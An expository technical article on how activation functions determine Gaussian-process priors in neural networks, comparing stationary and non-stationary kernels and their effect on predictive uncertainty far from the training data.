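# Stationary and non-stationary function priors in neural networks, and over-confidence far from the training data

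## Function priors, stationarity and confidence

A function prior is the probability distribution over input-output functions that a model assumes before it is fitted to any data. For a neural network, this distribution follows from the architecture and from the distribution of the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The prior has little effect on predictions near plentiful data but a large effect far from the data, where little else determines them. For example, an ordinary network trained to recognise handwritten digits will often label a photograph of a shoe as a digit with near certainty. One explanation in the literature for this over-confidence is that common networks have non-stationary priors, meaning priors whose statistical properties differ between regions of input space.

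Consider a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the input x by its own weights w, adds a constant b (the bias) and passes the result through an activation function σ. The output is a weighted sum over the m units:

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁ᵀx + b₁) + … + vₘσ(wₘᵀx + bₘ)

ReLU, a common activation function, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, another activation function, is an S-shaped curve that levels off on both sides. Drawing every weight of a network at random produces a random function, and some shapes come up far more often than others. This distribution over functions is a prior, which D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe as implicit. The choice of architecture and weight distribution determines it, without anyone specifying it directly.

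An ordinary network, called a point-estimate network here, ends training with one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps a distribution over the weights. Bayes' rule gives more probability to weights that fit the data well, and the network averages its predictions over the resulting distribution, called the posterior. Because only a BNN has a posterior, the prior has exact consequences for the uncertainty of the predictions only in a BNN.

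### Gaussian processes and their predictions

Reasoning about random functions through their weights is awkward. A Gaussian process (GP) describes them directly. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, the standard textbook, define it by one requirement on a family of random variables: whichever finite set of them one picks, their joint distribution is Gaussian. The variables in question are the function's values at different inputs. Two functions fix the whole process, a mean m(x) = E[f(x)] and a covariance function, or kernel:

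k(x, x′) = E[(f(x) − m(x))(f(x′) − m(x′))]

If k(x, x′) is large and positive, the random functions tend to lie above their mean at both inputs or below it at both. If it is zero, the value at x carries no information about the value at x′. The prior variance at x is k(x, x). This is relevant to neural networks because a network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its hidden layer grows infinitely wide.

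Suppose there are n training inputs, and each observed target is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance s². Let the prior mean be zero. The posterior for the function's value at a new input x∗ is then Gaussian too, with

mean = k∗ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k∗

Here y is the list of targets, K is the n × n matrix of prior covariances between the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix, so s²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K. The vector k∗ holds the covariances between the new input x∗ and each training input, which measure how much each observation bears on the prediction at x∗. Multiplying by the inverse of K + s²I gives less weight to observations that are noisy or that duplicate one another.

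The mean is a weighted sum of the targets. Multiplying in the other order shows that it is also a sum of n kernel functions k(xᵢ, x∗), one for each training input, with coefficients (K + s²I)⁻¹y. So outside the data the mean can only take shapes that combinations of these functions take there.

The posterior variance at x∗ is the prior variance k(x∗, x∗) minus a non-negative term that represents the information the data supply about f(x∗). The formula does not include the targets, as the textbook's chapter *Regression* points out. For a given kernel and noise level, the variance at x∗ therefore depends only on where the training inputs lie. Surprising targets widen the error bars only if the modeller uses them to re-tune the kernel or the noise level, as practitioners commonly do.

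### Stationary kernels and their spectra

A kernel is stationary when it depends on x and x′ only through the difference x − x′, so that shifting all inputs by the same amount changes nothing. With a constant mean, the same then holds for every joint distribution of a Gaussian process. The usual example is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called squared exponential:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²)

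The length-scale ℓ sets how far the input must move before the function can change much. According to the chapter *Covariance Functions*, a random function from this prior in one dimension crosses zero going upwards on average 1/(2πℓ) times per unit of input. The prior variance k(x, x) is 1 everywhere.

With ℓ = 1, s² = 0.1 and a single observation, y = 2, the two posterior formulas give a mean of 1.82 and a variance of 0.09 at the observed input. One length-scale away, the mean is 1.10 and the variance is 0.67. Three length-scales away, the mean is 0.02 and the variance exceeds 0.999, so both have almost returned to their prior values of 0 and 1. This return is called reversion to the prior.

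A non-stationary model can still become less certain far from the training data, as Bayesian linear regression does. With Gaussian priors on the slope and intercept, its kernel is a constant plus the product x·x′. This kernel is non-stationary because shifting the inputs changes it, although rotating them about the origin does not. The prior variance grows with the square of the distance from the origin, and the posterior error bars widen as the test input gets larger.

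Stationarity alone also does not guarantee reversion to the prior far from the data. The kernel cos(x − x′) depends only on the difference between inputs, but its correlations do not decay with distance. Every function drawn from this prior is periodic, so a few observations in one place determine it everywhere. D'Angelo and Henning fit a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel to periodic data and find that its uncertainty does not reflect where the data lie. They present this as a trade-off, since the periodic prior had about half the mean squared error of an RBF prior on held-out data, but its uncertainty was useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

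The difference between the RBF and cosine kernels is easiest to see in terms of frequency. Bochner's theorem states that a function is the kernel of a (mean-square continuous) stationary process exactly when it is a sum or integral of waves with non-negative weights. If those weights form a smooth density S, then in one dimension, with r = x − x′,

k(r) = (1/2π)∫S(ω)exp(iωr)dω

The spectral density S(ω) gives the amount of the prior's variance at frequency ω, and setting r = 0 recovers the total variance. (Textbooks place the factors of 2π differently; Rasmussen and Williams count frequency in cycles, which removes the factor in front.) For the RBF kernel, S(ω) = √(2π)·ℓ·exp(−ℓ²ω²/2), a bell curve around zero. A longer length-scale makes the bell narrower, so the random functions vary more slowly. Rougher functions have spectra that fall off less steeply at high frequencies.

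The cosine kernel has no spectral density because all its variance is at a single frequency. When a stationary prior does have a spectral density, its kernel k(r) goes to zero as r grows, by the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma. Its correlations therefore vanish at long range, as reversion to the prior requires.

### Confidence and uncertainty

A classifier with C classes produces C real numbers for each input x, the logits f₁(x), …, f_C(x). The softmax function converts them to probabilities by dividing exp(fⱼ(x)) for each class j by the sum of all C exponentials. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities, so it lies between 1/C and 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, and a difference of 10 gives more than 99.99%. The softmax formula does not include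 the distance from x to the training data.

Over-confidence is confidence higher than the model's accuracy or evidence warrants. When inputs have correct labels, one can test for it by counting how many of the predictions made with 90% confidence are right, which should be about 90%. When a digit classifier receives an image of a shoe, every answer is wrong, so its confidence has to be judged against the evidence instead. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider it a minimal requirement that a classifier make no confident predictions where it had no training data. With ten classes, its confidence there would ideally be near 10%.

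Low confidence can come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty as randomness in the process that generates the data, such as label noise or overlapping classes. More examples of the same kind do not remove it, although measuring an additional feature sometimes does. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which function is right, and it should shrink as data accumulate. Suppose a BNN gives an image a 50% chance of being a cat. Every plausible network might assign 50% because the photograph is blurred. Alternatively, half of the networks might assign 100% to cat and the other half 100% to dog, in which case more data could resolve the disagreement.

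For a Gaussian process, the posterior variance of f(x∗) measures the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and s² is the irreducible part. D'Angelo and Henning use the posterior standard deviation, and for BNNs the corresponding disagreement between sampled networks. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object, with some justification, that the literature uses "epistemic" for density-based, information-based and variance-based measures that need not agree. Naming the measure resolves most of that objection. They also dispute the common assumption, which they trace to Kendall and Gal (2017), that epistemic uncertainty automatically increases outside the data.

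A thought experiment from D'Angelo and Henning shows why that assumption fails. In it, the model contains only two candidate functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out h, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input. Such uncertainty remains far from the data only if the prior contains many functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere. The RBF prior contains such functions, which explains its good reputation.

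### Three meanings of "far from the data"

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those in the distribution that the training data came from. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the term has no universal mathematical definition, and they use it for inputs that are improbable under the training distribution or outside its support. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shift, which changes an input's appearance but keeps its label, from semantic shift, which introduces a class absent from training. The terminology is not settled, and the OOD-detection paper *COOkeD* (2025) follows a convention that still counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, on the grounds that a classifier should be able to handle them.

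For the question of over-confidence, it helps to separate three situations that authors often run together.

In the theorems, going "far" from the training data means multiplying an input x by a number α and letting α grow without bound. This is convenient for proofs but has no counterpart among images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem on ReLU networks needs an unbounded domain and does not directly apply to images.

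Most experiments use unrelated images inside the valid pixel range, such as clothing or random noise for a network that has learned digits. Their distance from the training images is limited, however strange they look to a person. Two greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels can be at most 28 units apart, the distance between an all-black and an all-white one. At that distance, an RBF kernel on raw pixels with ℓ = 7 gives a covariance of 0.0003, so the prediction for one image stays close to the prior after training on the other. With ℓ = 28 the covariance is 0.61, and training on one would still strongly affect the prediction for the other. A stationary prior with a spectral density guarantees reversion to the prior in the limit of large α, but inside the pixel range reversion depends on the length-scale.

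Distance between learned features can be an even poorer guide. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the training task didn't require the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat.

The last case is a mild shift of a familiar input, such as a digit rotated by thirty degrees or a street scene in fog. These inputs still have a correct label, so we can measure accuracy, and over-confidence has its ordinary meaning. The model's confidence should fall as its accuracy does, but its predictions should not revert fully to the prior, because the training data are still informative.

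### The claim

Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021) state in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* that all standard activation functions, including ReLU and the sigmoid, induce non-stationarity, and that "non-stationary models can easily result in over-confidence outside the observed data". They argue that stationary models revert to the prior and so behave conservatively. They propose periodic activation functions, such as the sine, to induce stationarity in networks.

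The step from activation to kernel can be checked by calculation, but the step from kernel to over-confidence is harder to justify. "Can easily" is a cautious phrase, and a non-stationary prior may instead produce growing uncertainty, as it does in linear regression. To support the step to over-confidence, Meronen and colleagues cite Hein and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Ulmer and Cinà on ReLU classifiers. But the theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns a single network with fixed weights and involves no prior or kernel. A further argument is needed to show that such a network is over-confident because its architecture has a non-stationary prior. The theorem also concerns inputs scaled to infinity, whereas the image experiments of Meronen and colleagues use rotated digits and unfamiliar pictures within the pixel range.

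## How an activation function determines the prior

Neal (1994) derived the Gaussian-process limit of wide random networks. In this limit, the activation function affects the prior only through the kernel, so one can calculate the kernel of each standard activation and check whether it is stationary.

### From random weights to a Gaussian process

We again use the network f(x) with one layer of m hidden units. We draw the incoming weights and bias of every hidden unit independently from one distribution, and the output weights vⱼ independently with mean zero and variance 1/m. At a fixed input, f(x) is then a sum of m independent, identically distributed terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as m grows. For several inputs at once, each unit contributes a vector with one value per input. These vectors are independent, so by the multivariate version of the theorem their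 sum becomes jointly Gaussian, as a Gaussian process requires.

Williams's *Computing with infinite networks* assumes a bounded activation, which guarantees that all moments of the hidden units' outputs exist. ReLU is unbounded, but with Gaussian weights its outputs still have finite variance, which is all the central limit theorem requires.

The prior mean is zero because the output weights have mean zero. In the covariance, products of two different units average to zero for the same reason. This leaves m equal terms, each with a factor 1/m:

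k(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x + b)σ(w·x′ + b)]

An output bias would add a constant to this kernel, and larger output weights would scale it up. Neither affects whether it is stationary. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents the same derivation and contrasts the resulting non-stationary kernel with the RBF kernel.

The 1/m scaling is essential. If the output weights kept a fixed variance, the variance of f(x) would grow in proportion to the width, and if their variance shrank faster than 1/m, the random function would flatten to zero. Williams points out that putting a further prior on the shared variance of the output weights makes the units dependent, so the central limit theorem no longer applies. Neal also considered output weights from non-Gaussian stable distributions, whose tails are so heavy that their variance is infinite, and these have quite different effects.

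The covariance calculation holds for any number of hidden units m, so a network with 30 has exactly the same prior mean and covariance as an infinite one. Width affects only how close the distribution is to a Gaussian. A non-stationary kernel is therefore not an artefact of the infinite-width limit. Williams expected the distribution to approach a Gaussian at a rate of 1/√m. In experiments, networks with one input needed hundreds of hidden units to predict about as well as the Gaussian process, though sometimes ten were enough.

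With Gaussian weights and biases the kernel becomes much easier to compute. The expectation runs over all d weights and the bias of a unit, but these enter only through two numbers, z = w·x + b and z′ = w·x′ + b, which are jointly Gaussian. Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points*, use this reduction to derive kernels for newer activations. Let each incoming weight have variance 1 and the bias variance β². Then

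Var(z) = ‖x‖² + β², Cov(z, z′) = x·x′ + β²

A bias acts like the weight on one extra input whose value is always β. The kernel depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, so rotating all inputs about the origin leaves it unchanged, but shifting them may change it.

### ReLU

For ReLU without biases, Cho and Saul solved the integral in 2009. With θ the angle between x and x′,

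k(x, x′) = (1/2π)‖x‖‖x′‖(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)

*Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) describes the arc-cosine kernels as a family that imitates a large network of random threshold units. The order-0 kernel corresponds to the step function, the order-1 kernel to ReLU, and higher-order kernels to powers of ReLU.

Setting x = x′, so that θ = 0, gives the prior variance ‖x‖²/2. The factor of one half arises because z is negative as often as it is positive, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The function values at two inputs at right angles have correlation 1/π, or about 0.32. At opposite inputs the correlation is 0, since any unit that is active at x is off at −x.

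For any positive c, the angle between x and cx is zero, so f(x) and f(cx) have covariance c‖x‖²/2 and correlation 1. This is because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so every random function from this prior satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x). The function's value at one point on a ray from the origin therefore determines its values along the whole ray.

This result doesn't depend much on the weights being Gaussian. Any rotation-invariant distribution with the same variance gives the same kernel, because the length of w only scales the unit's output. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) examines other weight distributions and plots samples from a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units next to the theoretical curve.

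Adding biases changes the prior near the origin but has little effect far away. A tutorial from RBC Borealis, a research institute, works through a one-input example in which the weights have variance 1 and the hidden and output biases have variance 0.5. Its formulas give a prior variance of 0.75 at x = 0 and 50.75 at x = 10. The correlation between f(0) and f(1) is 0.81, but the correlation between f(10) and f(11) is above 0.9999. A stationary prior would give the same correlation for both pairs. In the tutorial's plots, random functions change in complicated ways near the origin and straighten into lines farther out.

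### Sigmoids and step functions

Williams solved the integral for the error function, erf, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and closely resembles tanh after rescaling. Write q for ‖x‖² + β², q′ for ‖x′‖² + β², and r for x·x′ + β². The result is the arcsine kernel:

k(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin(2r / √((1 + 2q)(1 + 2q′)))

Its variance approaches 1 far from the origin. With β = 1, it is 0.46 at the origin, 0.94 at a distance of 10 and 0.99 at a distance of 100. When both inputs are far from the origin, the kernel is close to 1 − 2θ/π, which depends only on the angle θ between them. Points in the same direction have a correlation near 1, and points in opposite directions have a correlation near −1. Williams attributes the negative correlation to saturation, because for most directions of the weight vector w, a unit outputs about +1 at one of the two points and about −1 at the other.

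The logistic sigmoid equals ½ + ½tanh(z/2). The cross terms between the constant and the tanh term average to zero, so the sigmoid's kernel is ¼ plus a quarter of the kernel for tanh(z/2). It therefore shares the behaviour of erf, apart from a constant and a rescaling.

For a step function, which outputs 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the kernel is the probability that a random unit is on at both inputs. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) gives a short geometric proof of its value. In the plane through x, x′ and the origin, the random weight vector points in a uniformly random direction. The directions that turn the unit on at x fill a half-circle, as do those for x′, and the two half-circles overlap on an arc of length π − θ. Dividing by the full circle gives

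k(x, x′) = (π − θ)/2π

Without biases, the kernel does not depend on the lengths of the inputs, as *Additive function approximation in the brain* (2019) notes, and the variance is ½ everywhere. The kernel is still not stationary, because the pairs (x, 3x) and (−x, x) both differ by 2x but have covariances of ½ and 0, respectively.

### Where the units bend

These kernels change under translation because, with zero-centred weights and biases, the hidden units' hyperplanes w·x + b = 0 cluster around the origin. At its hyperplane, a ReLU bends, a step function jumps and a sigmoid passes through its midpoint.

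In one dimension, a ReLU unit with weight w and bias b bends at x = −b/w. If w and b are independent standard Gaussians, this ratio has a Cauchy distribution, so half of all bends fall between −1 and 1. The interval from 0 to 1 contains a quarter of them, but the interval from 10 to 11 contains only 0.29%, so the slope of a ReLU function changes very little far from the origin.

For a unit that outputs the sign of z, the kernel depends only on the distribution of the bend's location. The outputs at x and x′ have opposite signs exactly when the bend lies between x and x′, so their covariance is 1 minus twice the probability that it does. The covariance is 0.5 between inputs 0 and 1, and 0.994 between inputs 10 and 11.

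With d inputs, the bend is a flat surface at distance |b|/‖w‖ from the origin. How tightly these surfaces cluster around the origin depends on the scaling of the weights. For images of 28 by 28 pixels with weights and biases of variance 1, ‖w‖ is about 28, and more than 98% of the surfaces pass within 0.1 of the all-black image, which is 28 units from the all-white image. It is also common to give each incoming weight variance 1/d, which makes ‖w‖ close to 1 and puts the surfaces at a typical distance of about β.

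Making β larger spreads the bends out and widens the region in which the prior looks stationary, but it helps less than one might hope because it also increases the distance over which functions vary. For sign units in one dimension, the covariance near the origin is approximately 1 − (2/πβ)|x − x′|, which depends only on the difference between inputs. Neal described such priors as locally Brownian, meaning that their random functions are as jagged as the path of a diffusing particle. But the approximation holds only over distances much shorter than β, and the correlation barely falls over such distances.

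Williams attributed the non-stationarity to weight distributions centred on zero, and *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (Meronen, Irwanto and Solin, 2020) repeats this explanation. It is incomplete, since the activation sin z + cos z gives a stationary prior with zero-centred weights. In a later paper on periodic activations, Meronen and colleagues add the missing part of the explanation, which is that the non-linearity of ReLU, step and sigmoid networks is concentrated around the origin. The non-linearity of a periodic activation recurs across its whole input range.

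### Derivation: a test for constant variance

A stationary kernel gives the same prior variance k(x, x) at every input. One can test an activation function for this property without solving for its kernel.

With Gaussian weights and biases, z has mean zero and variance q = ‖x‖² + β², and the prior variance is E[σ(z)²]. Because z and −z are equally likely,

k(x, x) = ½E[g(z)], where g(z) = σ(z)² + σ(−z)²

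The prior variance is constant exactly when g(z) = σ(z)² + σ(−z)² is constant, except possibly on a set of zero length. If g is constant, the variance is too. For the converse, q takes every value from β² upwards as x moves away from the origin, so a constant variance means that g has the same average under every zero-mean Gaussian with variance q ≥ β². Substituting t = z² turns this average into a Laplace transform, an integral against exp(−λt) with λ = 1/(2q). A function whose Laplace transform is zero over an interval of λ is itself zero, except possibly on a set of zero length. Applying this to the difference between g and its average shows that g is constant, with the same possible exception.

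For ReLU this sum is z², and for the logistic sigmoid it rises from ½ at z = 0 towards 1 as |z| grows. Both fail because the sum varies with z. The sign function passes, with a sum of 2. The function sin z + cos z also passes, because (sin z + cos z)² + (cos z − sin z)² = 2.

If an activation is split into an even part e(z) and an odd part o(z), then g = 2(e² + o²), so the activation passes the test when the point (e(z), o(z)) stays on a circle around the origin as z varies. For sin z + cos z, the parts are cos z and sin z, and the point moves around the unit circle. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) uses the same split to study which functions infinitely wide networks can represent. For ReLU, the parts are ½|z| and ½z, so a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases is always the sum of an even function and a linear one.

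An activation can fail by a little or a lot. D'Angelo and Henning give the kernel of the cosine activation, which in the notation used here is

k(x, x′) = ½exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) + ½exp(−‖x + x′‖²/2 − 2β²)

The term in x + x′ makes the prior non-stationary, but with β = 1 it adds at most 0.07, so the prior variance only falls from 0.57 at the origin to 0.50 far away. A sine activation with a Gaussian bias fails to be stationary in a similar way. Meronen and colleagues avoid this by drawing the bias uniformly over a full period, which the test does not cover because it assumes a Gaussian bias.

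Constant variance is necessary for stationarity but not sufficient. The sign function has constant variance, but its correlations depend on angle. The square root of the logistic sigmoid is smoother and also has constant variance, because the sigmoid's values at z and −z add up to 1. To see why neither function gives a stationary prior, compare the pairs (x, 3x) and (−x, x). Both are separated by 2x, so a stationary prior would give them the same covariance. If an activation levels off at height a on the right and c on the left, then as x grows, the covariance tends to (a² + c²)/2 for the first pair and ac for the second. These limits agree only if a = c. An S-shaped activation levels off at two different heights, so it cannot give a stationary prior under Gaussian weights, even if its variance is constant. Meronen and colleagues show that the whole kernel for sin z + cos z depends only on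 x − x′.

### GELU, SiLU and tanh

Many recent networks use smooth activation functions similar to ReLU. GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. SiLU, also called swish, is z/(1 + exp(−z)). Both are close to z for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones.

Tsuchida and colleagues solved the GELU integral. With q, q′ and r as before, and D = (1 + q)(1 + q′) − r², their kernel simplifies to

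k(x, x′) = r/4 + (r/2π)arctan(r/√D) + (qq′D + r²)/(2π(1 + q)(1 + q′)√D)

Far from the origin, the variance for GELU approaches that for ReLU, q/2. Closer to the origin, scaling GELU's input does not scale its output by exactly the same factor, so f(cx) and f(x) are no longer perfectly correlated, even without biases. Tsuchida and colleagues also give a kernel for ELU, another smoothed ReLU, but warn that its exponential terms can cause numerical problems with many data points.

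The catalogue of exact kernels in *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (Han, Zandieh and colleagues, 2022) has no entry for SiLU or tanh. D'Angelo and Henning say that the kernels for tanh and the logistic sigmoid have no known closed form, and they estimate them by random sampling. Han and colleagues instead approximate the activation by a finite sum of Hermite polynomials, which suit averages over Gaussians, and they bound the resulting error.

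The variance test can be applied without a closed form. SiLU and tanh both fail it, because g grows like z² for SiLU and rises from 0 to 2 for tanh. The table gives the prior variance for two values of q, with output weights scaled as above and no output bias. The variances for SiLU, tanh and the logistic sigmoid require numerical integration.

| Activation | Closed-form kernel | Variance at q = 1 | Variance at q = 100 | Far from the origin |
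|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | yes | 0.50 | 50.0 | grows as q/2 |
| GELU | yes | 0.43 | 50.0 | approaches q/2 |
| SiLU | none known | 0.36 | 49.9 | approaches q/2 |
| erf | yes | 0.46 | 0.94 | levels off at 1 |
| tanh | none known | 0.39 | 0.92 | levels off at 1 |
| Logistic sigmoid | none known | 0.29 | 0.46 | levels off at ½ |
| Step | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | constant |
| sin + cos | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | constant |

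Among the non-stationary activations, ReLU, GELU and SiLU give a prior variance that grows without limit, while the S-shaped functions give one that rises and then levels off.

### Deep networks

The central-limit argument extends to deeper networks one layer at a time. Let the weights into each layer have variance ω² divided by the number of units they come from, and let the biases have variance β². The inputs to the first hidden layer have covariance

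k⁰(x, x′) = β² + ω²(x·x′)/d

As the hidden layers grow wide, the covariance after each further layer follows from the one before:

kˡ⁺¹(x, x′) = β² + ω²E[σ(z)σ(z′)]

Here z and z′ are Gaussian with mean zero, variances kˡ(x, x) and kˡ(x′, x′), and covariance kˡ(x, x′), so each step uses only these three numbers from the previous layer.

Rotating the inputs leaves all three numbers unchanged, so rotation invariance holds at every depth. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) therefore classifies multilayer networks as isotropic but non-stationary, where "isotropic" means only rotation-invariant.

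Adding more layers of the same kind does not restore stationarity. If an activation fails the variance test, the variance after one hidden layer takes a range of values as x changes. The Laplace argument works for any such range, so the variance after every later layer also depends on x. For ReLU without biases, each layer multiplies the variance by ω²/2. The popular He initialisation sets ω² = 2 to keep the signal scale steady across layers. The prior variance is then proportional to ‖x‖² at any depth, and f(cx) = c·f(x) still holds.

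When a network mixes activations, whether its prior is stationary depends on their order. If the first hidden layer has a stationary kernel, every later layer has one too, whatever its activation, because the inputs to the kernel recursion are then two constant variances and a covariance that depends only on x − x′. Suppose instead that a layer of sin + cos units follows a layer of ReLU units without biases. Its kernel depends on E[(z − z′)²], which for the ReLU kernel is proportional to 2‖x‖² for the pair (x, 3x) and to ‖x‖² for the pair (−x, x), although both pairs differ by 2x. The prior is therefore non-stationary, even though its variance is constant.

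Depth does change the prior in other ways. Two inputs at right angles have correlation 0.32 after one hidden ReLU layer without biases, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The correlation tends to 1 as layers are added, which Tsuchida and colleagues call a kernel fixed point. In the limit of infinite depth, every function from the prior of a leaky-ReLU network (which has a small slope for negative inputs instead of zero) is constant on each sphere around the origin. GELU and ELU networks can avoid this. When Tsuchida and colleagues fitted noisy samples of a sine wave around a circle with kernels up to 64 layers deep, the deep ReLU kernels underfitted and the deep GELU kernels overfitted. At finite depth, adding layers changes which functions the prior favours more than which functions it can represent. Holzmüller and Schölpple prove that, on a sphere, ReLU kernels with random biases generate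 equivalent function spaces at every depth.

If all inputs lie on a sphere of radius R, then ‖x − x′‖² = 2R² − 2x·x′, so any rotation-invariant kernel depends only on the distance between inputs. The ReLU prior then has constant variance, and its correlation falls steadily with distance, reaching zero for opposite points when there are no biases. Holzmüller and Schölpple note that practitioners often normalise inputs so that their lengths are close to √d. On such data the prior differs little from a stationary one with a similar correlation curve. The difference appears when the input's length changes, which is all that changes in the theorems about scaling x to αx.

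## What each prior predicts away from the data

The training data influence a Gaussian process's prediction at a new input x∗ only through k∗, the vector of prior covariances with the training inputs. If every entry of k∗ goes to zero, so do the weighted sum of targets in the posterior mean and the term subtracted from the prior variance, and the prediction returns to the prior mean and variance at x∗.

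A simple bound shows how quickly this happens. All eigenvalues of K + s²I are at least s², so if no entry of k∗ exceeds δ in absolute value, n observations can lower the variance at x∗ by at most nδ²/s². For example, with an RBF kernel of prior variance 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, 1,000 observations lower the variance by less than 0.01 at any input more than 4.1 length-scales from all of them. The data's effect on the mean shrinks in proportion to the covariances, but their effect on the variance shrinks with the square, so the variance returns nearly to its prior value while the mean is still returning to its own.

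This argument requires only that the covariances with the training inputs approach zero, not that the kernel is stationary. A prior can have either property without the other. Stationarity makes the prior variance k(x, x) the same everywhere, so the uncertainty to which the model returns does not depend on where x∗ lies.

### One observation under five priors

Suppose the only observation is y = 1 at x = 1, with noise variance 0.01. The posterior formulas then reduce to

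mean = k(x, 1)/(k(1, 1) + 0.01)

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, 1)²/(k(1, 1) + 0.01)

The table applies them to five kernels:

- the RBF kernel with ℓ = 1;
- the ReLU kernel without biases, scaled so that k(x, x′) = xx′ for positive inputs;
- the error-function kernel with weights and biases of variance 1;
- a locally stationary kernel, which multiplies the RBF kernel by the envelope exp(−x²/18)exp(−x′²/18);
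- the exp-sine-squared kernel exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/2)), which is stationary and repeats with period 2.

Each cell gives the posterior mean, then the posterior variance.

| Prior | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 10 | x → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.13, 0.98 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0, 1 |
| ReLU | 0.99, 0.01 | 2.97, 0.09 | 9.90, 0.99 | 0.99x, 0.0099x² |
| Error function | 0.98, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.26 | 0.81, 0.54 | 0.73, 0.68 |
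| RBF with envelope | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.09, 0.36 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0, 0 |
| Periodic | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.13, 0.98 | repeats |

At x = 10 the RBF and ReLU priors have almost the same posterior variance, 1.00 and 0.99, but for different reasons. The RBF prior variance was 1, and the observation did not change it. The ReLU prior variance was 100, and one observation nine units away reduced it by 99%. The observation determines the slope of the function to within about 10%, and without biases the slope determines the function at every positive input.

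The ReLU posterior variance still grows without limit, so beyond about x = 10 this model has wider error bars than the RBF model. But its mean grows in proportion to its standard deviation, which is 0.0995x. The mean is 9.95 standard deviations above zero at every positive x, so the model remains practically certain that the function is positive there. At negative inputs, the bias-free kernel has zero covariance with the observation, so the posterior equals the prior.

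The value 9.95 depends on leaving out the biases. If the hidden units have biases of variance 1, a ReLU function can bend between x = 1 and the far inputs, and the ratio of posterior mean to standard deviation approaches 0.81 as x grows. A second observation, y = 2 at x = 2, raises that limit to 3.5. More generally, k(x, xᵢ) eventually grows in proportion to x for each training input, so the posterior mean and standard deviation do too. Their ratio tends to a constant that depends on the data, whereas under the RBF prior it tends to zero.

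Under the error-function prior, the observation never loses its influence entirely. As x goes to infinity, the variance rises only to 0.68, below the prior variance of 1, and the mean tends to 0.73. As x goes to minus infinity, the variance has the same limit but the mean tends to −0.73, although the data contain no negative value. The mean becomes negative because S-shaped units make function values on opposite sides of the origin negatively correlated.

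The envelope has the opposite effect. Far from the data, its covariances with the observation vanish, so the model reverts to its prior. This prevents over-confidence only where the prior is uncertain, and the envelope's prior variance also vanishes. At x = 10, the posterior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.004.

The exp-sine-squared kernel, like the cosine kernel, is stationary, but its predictions don't revert to the prior with distance from the data. The prediction at x = 1,001 is the same as at x = 1. Half a period from the observation, the variance is 0.98, but observations spread over one full period would make the variance small at every input. Meronen and colleagues link stationarity to reversion, and this link does hold for the Matérn kernels they go on to discuss. These are a family of stationary kernels with adjustable smoothness that includes the RBF kernel as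 a limit.

The paper's one-dimensional regression comparison, with several observations, agrees with the rest of the table. The posterior mean continued the local trend of the data under the infinite-width ReLU prior, and levelled off under the step and sigmoid priors. The locally stationary models returned to a mean of zero, and the models' variance dropped to zero far enough from the data.

### Posterior variance and the density of the data

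With more than one input, "away from the data" can also mean the gaps between groups of observations, and a useful measure of uncertainty should be high there too. D'Angelo and Henning tested whether this holds for the priors of common networks. They wanted to separate the prior's effects from the errors of approximate inference, which most experiments with BNNs mix together.

One experiment used 20 training inputs from two round clusters in the plane, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), with the task treated as regression so that the Gaussian-process posterior was exact. With the RBF kernel, the posterior standard deviation was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. An infinitely wide network with cosine activations gave qualitatively the same result, as expected from its nearly stationary kernel. An infinitely wide RBF network, whose units respond to the distance between the input and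 a centre, also gave this result near the clusters, but its uncertainty faded towards the edges of the plot because of its kernel's envelope. With an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, the uncertainty did not follow the data.

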